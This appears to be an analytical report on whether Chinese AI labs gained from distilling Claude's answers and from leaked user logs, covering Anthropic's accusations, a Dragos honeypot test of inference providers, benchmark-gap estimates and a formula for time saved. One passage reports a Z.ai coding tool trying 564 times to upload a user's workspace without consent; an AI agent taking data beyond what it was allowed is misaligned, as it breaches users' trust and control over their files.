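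Forwarding these requests also gave Anthropic access to them. A lab that forwards requests to get better answers loses any exclusive access it had to them. If Moonshot sent a customer's code to Claude, Anthropic received real prompts from a rival's product without buying them. Anthropic doesn't train on API traffic by default, but its investigators could read enough to describe individual customers' projects.

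### Replies and an official inquiry

Anthropic says Alibaba used the transcripts to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and that Moonshot and Xiaomi also collected Claude's answers for training. It attributes the campaigns to particular labs with high confidence. It is more cautious about Zhipu, saying the lab "likely" used the results throughout its training.

Outsiders can't easily check these claims, because much of the evidence is in Anthropic's own logs. Anthropic is well placed to recognise forwarded traffic, and it would be taking a risk by naming seven companies without good grounds. But it loses business to cheaper Chinese models and campaigns for tighter controls on chip exports, so it benefits if people believe that its rivals' progress depends on copying. It can also observe what a lab does with Claude much better than what the lab does with the answers, so its evidence of collection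 is probably stronger than its evidence of training, except where engineers used Claude to run the training itself.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

The accusations caused trouble for the labs at home. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had sent sensitive user data to Claude. Dellinger (2026), in *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims*, reported that the regulator had questioned executives from several leading labs before concentrating on the two companies.

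Chinese rules in force since August 2023 forbid providers of public AI services from unlawfully passing on users' inputs and usage records. The inquiry suggests that officials took the accusation seriously, but it doesn't confirm that the accusation is true. The inquiry also concerns Chinese data reaching an American company, so even a finding against both labs might not show whether they trained on Claude's answers.

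### Leaks at the companies that run models

Logs can also leak without a lab or a reseller intending it. From July to November 2026, the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained a unique web link and credentials for an empty account on Amazon's cloud, so any attempt to use either one showed that somebody had read that prompt. Moore (2026) reported the results in *Three breaches, endless leaks*.

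Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that attackers had broken into at least three companies that run models for others, and that none knew until Dragos told them. The earliest break-in dated from mid-July. In the largest, in late October, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent to that company during a few short periods, which contained a couple of hundred Amazon keys. The companies were handling real customers' requests at the same time, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

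Zero data retention, under which a provider shouldn't routinely store requests, gave limited protection. In two of the three cases, the stolen requests included some that Dragos had marked for it. *Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026), a German blog post about the test, adds that some of the stolen keys came from requests the provider had rejected before any model ran. The attackers were evidently copying requests as they arrived, so they didn't need a stored log.

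Dragos also found sellers reading prompts without any break-in. Some marketplaces send each request to the seller with the lowest price, and a seller who turns on logging can read and keep the request. The sellers Dragos traced looked like individuals on home internet connections. They tried the fake credentials by hand, one at a time, which looks like petty theft rather than a company assembling a training set.

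The attackers behind the largest break-in also behaved like credential thieves. They tested some keys within hours, searched for more and tried to create their own accounts. They could have sold the prompts afterwards, but nothing in the test suggests that they did.

Systems at MiniMax, a Chinese lab, opened the links in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those with a request not to collect or retain data. On 24 November MiniMax explained that a security monitoring system had extracted and stored links from some forwarded requests and opened some of them automatically. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax has since turned the mechanism off on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the links from its security logs. It found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third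 parties.

Scanning links for malicious sites is a common security measure, and Dragos recorded large American providers opening links too. An opened link therefore shows that a system processed the prompt, perhaps against the customer's wishes, but not that anyone added the prompt to a training set.

A provider can leak a user's request even if the router that forwarded it stores no text. OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, the addresses where providers offer particular models. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) states that some of these withdrawals were precautionary and that the test found no breach of OpenRouter itself. The page links to notices from three other companies, including one from Together about prompts that leaked in June and July.

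Agents can collect more data than any of these companies would see in a normal request. *Devs say Chinese AI company silently uploaded hundreds of megabytes* (Tyson, 2026) reports that Z.ai's coding tool tried 564 times to upload a 313-megabyte archive of local workspace data without asking for consent. Z.ai apologised and said it had fixed the problem. A copy of the workspace would be much more useful for building an environment than the few files in a router's log, but Tyson doesn't show that Z.ai trained on any of this data.

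### How strong the evidence is at each step

The table shows how strong the evidence is for each route. "Tested" means an outside investigator set up a check, "alleged" means a named company or researcher with access to relevant data reported it, and "inferred" means someone concluded it from circumstantial evidence. A dash means the lab collected the data itself and didn't need to buy it.

| Route | Collected | Sold | Obtained by a lab | Used in training |
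|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts that SenseTime bought | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged |
| Shou's 6 terabytes | Alleged | Unclear | No evidence | No evidence |
| MiniMax's reseller | Inferred | – | Inferred | Inferred |
| Requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded | Alleged | – | Alleged | Alleged |
| Sessions that Xiaomi replayed | Alleged | – | Alleged | Alleged |
| Break-ins and marketplace sellers | Tested | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |

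Outside testing has confirmed only that logs are collected. Dragos's method couldn't have detected training, because fake credentials only expose a thief who tries to use them. A lab that trains on the text has no reason to log in to anything, and it would probably remove the credentials first during routine cleaning.

To detect training, an investigator could instead plant an invented fact, such as a programming library that doesn't exist, and later ask new models about it. The fact would have to appear in many prompts, because models don't reliably memorize something they have seen once. It would also have to appear in the answers, because supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce them.

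A lab that used only the prompts in stolen logs for reinforcement learning would be much harder to catch with outside tests than one that copied Claude's answers. A model trained on the prompts alone would learn from its own attempts, and the invented library might never appear in them.

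## Whether access to logs shows up in the gap between labs

Outsiders can measure how good a lab's models are, but they can rarely prove which logs it trained on. If logs speed up competitors as much as some forecasters expect, labs that obtain logs should catch up faster than labs that don't, and the labs with the most users should be hard to catch. Public test scores allow a rough check of both predictions.

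### The gap at the end of 2026

Most estimates of the gap between labs compare open-weight models with closed ones. The best open-weight models come from China and the best closed ones from the United States, so these estimates also roughly measure how far Chinese labs trail American ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

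The figure depends on the date used. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the other 29 days had passed since then. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October. The gap on that date was 52 days.

In cybersecurity the gap is wider. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 has the highest score of any open-weight model on a cybersecurity index from the research group Epoch AI, but closed models had reached that level six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Britain's AI Security Institute tested two slightly older models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged one of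 those two models, GLM-5.2, significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months in reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture. Open-weight models trailed by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, between January and May 2026.

### Why the estimates differ

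The measured gap can vary by a factor of three depending on the benchmarks used, even for the same model in the same week. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that Kimi K3 in July was about 1.5 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index.

The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which are Kimi K3's strengths. Epoch doesn't choose the weights by hand. Its index assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is roughly

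σ(a(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch fits these values to many models and benchmarks at once, so a test that nearly every model passes hardly affects the ranking, while a poor result on a hard one can count for a lot. Kimi K3 did badly on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it scored below a version of GPT-5.2 that was seven months old.

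The measured gap also depends on whether labs can see a benchmark's questions. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the makers of the WeirdML benchmark, covers 17 benchmarks. For each one, it sets a series of target scores, usually five percentage points apart, and counts the months between the first closed model to reach a target and the first open one. In spring 2026, open models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions.

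The difference is probably because developers of open models train on public questions or very similar tasks. But part of it may come from how testers run the models. To keep private questions secret, some testers send them to outside companies that host the open model, and these companies sometimes run it badly. OpenAI also had access to FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and this may have helped a closed model reach some targets early.

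| Source | What it measured | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | 3 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.5 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 on Epoch's index | 4.4–5.3 |
| *How far behind are open models*, spring 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
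| *How far behind are open models*, spring 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |

The studies disagree on whether the gap is growing. *How far behind are open models* finds that it was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of language models into eras and find that open models take less time in each new era to match its first leading model. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, which began the era of reasoning models, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began the era of agents. Both findings can be true, because closed labs keep improving after the model that starts an era, and Cloutier and colleagues measure only how long open models take to match that first model.

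All of these estimates use public release dates, and labs finish models well before they release them. GPT-4 was ready 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. If American labs hold finished models three months longer than Chinese labs do, a three-month gap between release dates means a six-month gap between completion dates.

### Everyday work

Nobody has measured how many months apart the labs are on people's actual work, but there are signs that the gap is wider there than on benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own benchmarks, yet their firm, SemiAnalysis, prefers Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products, but largely to benchmarks being an imperfect guide to real work. An earlier model, GPT-5.2, also scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on their benchmarks without giving users a better experience.

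In July, Lambert and Brand discussed using Kimi K3 for programming. It wrote simpler, more readable code than OpenAI's Codex, but when Codex reviewed that code, it found unusual cases Kimi had missed. They think some benchmarks track common coding work reasonably well, and that Claude and GPT are most valuable for less common tasks.

If logs matter, they should matter most for rare tasks, because a lab can copy common tasks from public benchmarks but needs many users to find the rare ones. WeirdML also speculates that the gap is wider on real tasks, partly because closed labs get more feedback from real use. The same pattern would appear if Chinese labs trained harder for benchmarks, or if larger models handled unfamiliar tasks better. A wider gap on real tasks is therefore only weak evidence that logs are valuable.

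Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes an area that closed labs could dominate, possibly by using reinforcement learning directly on user feedback. This method requires current users rather than old logs.

### The American agencies' claim

The NSA, CISA and FBI made the strongest official claim about speed in a September 2026 joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and state that companies doing it on this scale see "significantly shorter AI development timelines" and spend less on training.

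The advisory's summary gives no figure for the time saved. As support, the agencies list which American models each company used and which skills it copied, such as legal work, creative writing and software engineering. The list can show that a lab collected answers, but not how long the lab would have needed without them.

The list for DeepSeek also has a problem with dates. According to the advisory, DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Among them are GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and the original R1 in January 2025, so it couldn't have used GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train them. DeepSeek later updated both models, and the agencies may mean those updates. Even so, most of the systems on the list can't explain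 how quickly DeepSeek developed the original versions.

The agencies make a more specific claim about Moonshot. They say it used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. As scaling01 points out, Anthropic launched Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Unless Moonshot had early access, most of the work on Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, must have been finished before Fable's answers were available. Those answers could still have helped with supervised fine-tuning or grading, and five weeks of good ones might have replaced several months of Moonshot's own work, but they can't explain how Moonshot built the rest of the model.

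The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate and useful research technique, but object to its use on this scale to copy restricted capabilities. Within the industry, Lambert and Brand think distillation helps Chinese labs, but less than people tend to assume. They argue that if it were enough to build a leading model, anyone could easily catch up with Kimi K3 by training on its answers, which they don't expect to happen.

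Neither side is neutral. The agencies want American companies to act against distillation, while Lambert favours open models and thinks the government should leave distillation alone. Lambert and Brand's claim is also vaguer and so easier to defend, since it would be true whether distillation explained 5% of the progress or 45%.

scaling01 tried to date the effect by looking for a sudden acceleration. Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since some time between August and October 2025, despite having less computing power. Distillation could be the cause. But it is also easier to follow a path that others have already found, labs can train specifically for the skills the index tests, and scaling01 was looking at the two fastest-growing Chinese labs, which may just have been lucky.

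None of this evidence separates the effect of having prompts from the effect of having answers. The advisory's summary mentions resellers only as a way for Chinese labs to hide requests to American models, and doesn't discuss buying other customers' requests. If distillation saved a lab six months, the prompts might account for almost none of that time or for much of it.

### Labs with many users and labs with few

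Labs differ enormously in how many users they have, which makes for a rough natural experiment. If the number of logs were decisive, the labs with the most users should have the best models.

| Company | Users | Recent standing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.2 billion a week | Shared first place on Epoch's index in October |
| Google | More than 1 billion a month for Gemini | Behind OpenAI and Anthropic in October |
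| Meta | More than 3 billion a day across its apps | Behind Kimi K3 in July |
| Anthropic | Fewer consumers, but many programmers and businesses | Shared first place in October; record score in November |
| Alibaba | Large shopping and cloud businesses | Close behind the best open-model makers in July |
| Moonshot | Relatively few | Best open-weight model in December |
| Zhipu | Relatively few | Best open-weight model for cybersecurity in October |

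The size of a lab's audience doesn't determine its rank. In July, Lambert and Brand ranked makers of open models, placing Moonshot and Zhipu at the frontier and Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek a step below as close competitors. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch's index, level with Claude Fable 5.1 but behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). That was the closest Google had been to the frontier since February. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

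ByteDance makes Doubao, one of China's most popular assistants, but it is harder to place because its main models are closed and so don't appear in rankings of open models. Epoch AI guesses in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that Doubao Pro was weak for the amount of computing that went into it. If so, having a popular assistant didn't make ByteDance's training especially efficient, but this is only a guess about one model.

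Anthropic is the best example for a narrower version of the argument, that the kind of use matters more than the amount. Cloutier and colleagues say that OpenAI and Google competed for the top scores on reasoning tests in 2024 and 2025 while Anthropic was making Claude the default coding agent. Anthropic then took the lead when agents became the main use of the strongest models. Its users had been giving Claude long programming tasks, whereas a large share of Meta's chats are probably casual. Coding sessions may teach a model more about being an agent than a far larger number of casual chats.

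But a lab's coding ability could easily be the cause of its coding logs rather than the result, because programmers choose models that write good code. A lab that gets good at coding for any reason will therefore collect a lot of coding logs. Moonshot and Zhipu also count against the idea that logs explain the gap, since they built strong coding agents without anything like Anthropic's user base. However, Anthropic accuses Moonshot of training on Claude's answers and sending some of its own customers' requests to Claude. If so, Moonshot isn't an example of a lab that did without either kind of data.

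### Compute, talent and focus

Several other differences between these labs are at least as large as the difference in logs. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch considers compute the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier.

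Compute doesn't explain the whole ranking either. Google has far more chips than Moonshot, but scaling01 reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July, behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch doubts that Chinese labs make up for their shortage of chips with better researchers, since American labs can outbid them. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

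Lambert and Brand put more weight on focus. The Chinese labs they visited had teams of 200 to 300 people, mostly in their mid-twenties, who all wanted to make one model very good and had no side projects. They suspect that Qwen's largest models have suffered from a lack of focus because Alibaba benefits so much from its small models, which bring developers to its cloud.

Users can also slow a lab down. OpenAI has to run its models for more than a billion people, and Anthropic for many businesses. This uses chips that could otherwise train the next model, and supporting customers takes employees' time. Moonshot has fewer customers to serve. A large user base might therefore improve a lab's data while leaving less compute and staff time for training, and a simple comparison between labs would show only the net effect.

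A comparison of seven or eight labs can't separate the effects of logs, compute, talent, focus, purchased data and distillation. It rules out only the strongest claim, that the lab with the most logs will lead whatever else it does. Logs could still give each lab a modest improvement that is hidden by larger differences between the labs.

A sudden change in one lab's access would be better evidence. SpaceX, which makes Grok, gained a very large supply of coding sessions when it bought Cursor. If such logs matter a lot, Grok should improve more at coding than at other tasks over its next few releases. But SpaceX also gained Cursor's engineers, its practice environments and its methods of training on live use, so a jump in coding wouldn't prove that the logs caused it.

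### How much text the labs collected

The amount of text that Chinese labs took from Claude is large by the standards of post-training. In its February report, Anthropic attributed about 16.4 million exchanges to Moonshot and MiniMax. Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per response, which gives roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. His own model, Olmo 3, had 20 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning data. He thinks making such a dataset ten times larger would be very reasonable, and that the Claude data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

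However, the number of tokens a lab has is a poor guide to how much it benefits from them. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into another model, though the result depends heavily on the model being trained. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%, while one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. If 4 billion tokens can do that much, a lab with 400 billion is unlikely to benefit a hundred times as much.

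Epoch guesses that distillation lets a lab reach a given level of ability with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. Lambert is more sceptical and doubts that anyone could easily measure its effect as a number of months.

Both estimates measure answers rather than prompts. Lambert's figure of 150 to 400 billion tokens is the assumed total length of Claude's responses. A lab that wanted only the prompts would have had at most 16.4 million of them, covering far fewer different tasks, because many were variations on the same templates.

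### How much time prompts could save

Since nobody has measured the effect of prompts on development time, the best available approach is to work out how large it could plausibly be. Logs can save time only on the work they replace. If a lab takes T months to produce a new model, spends a fraction f of that time building training tasks, and logs cut this work by a fraction s, the lab saves

T × f × s.

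Suppose a lab's release cycle lasts six months, building tasks takes a fifth of that time, and logs halve that work. The lab would save 6 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 months, or about 18 days. Even if logs replaced all of that work, the lab would save only 1.2 months. These inputs are invented, but the table shows how the result changes with them. The last column uses a cycle of 51 days, which is the average time between releases by OpenAI and Anthropic in the era of agents, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

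| Share of cycle spent building tasks | Reduction from logs | Saving in a six-month cycle | Saving in a 51-day cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 0.6 months | 5 days |
| 20% | 100% | 1.2 months | 10 days |
| 50% | 50% | 1.5 months | 13 days |
| 67% | 75% | 3 months | 26 days |

Logs could save a lab on a six-month cycle three months, all of Raschka's gap, only if the lab spent two-thirds of its time building tasks and logs eliminated three-quarters of that work. This seems unlikely, because a log contains no grader and only part of an environment.

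The time saved could be less than the formula gives. Labs can build tasks while the model is still learning from general text, so finishing the tasks early wouldn't bring the release forward. Chips may also be the bottleneck. Epoch AI points out that even a lab that instantly knew how to copy a rival's methods would still need to train a new model, which might take three months.

The published gaps are also too imprecise to show a saving of 18 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro's measured lag grew by 29 days in November without any change to the model, and two indexes' estimates for Kimi K3 differed by more than three months. Logs would have to save a lab several months before outsiders could see the effect in these figures, and outsiders would still have to rule out other causes. The lack of a visible effect is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit but hardly any evidence against a small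 one.

A lab that saves 0.6 months in every six-month cycle finishes the same work in 90% of the time. After a year, it would have done about 13.3 months' worth of work at its old pace, a gain of 1.3 months. At that rate, it would close a three-month gap in a little over two years. This assumes that the leaders gain nothing from logs of their own, and they certainly have such logs.

The saving would be much larger if building tasks were a lab's main constraint. Lambert thinks hard problems with good environments are the scarce resource in mathematics and coding, so the share could be well above a fifth for a lab that has enough chips. Xiaomi allegedly had Claude rebuild customers' environments from their sessions. If a lab could do this reliably for most sessions, logs would save it a large part of the most expensive work, and the bottom row of the table would be less far-fetched.

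The formula also assumes that the lab would have built the same tasks later without the logs. This assumption doesn't fit a log that reveals a kind of work the lab had never thought of. Without that log, the lab might not have trained for that work until somebody else pointed out the weakness, which could take much longer than a release cycle.
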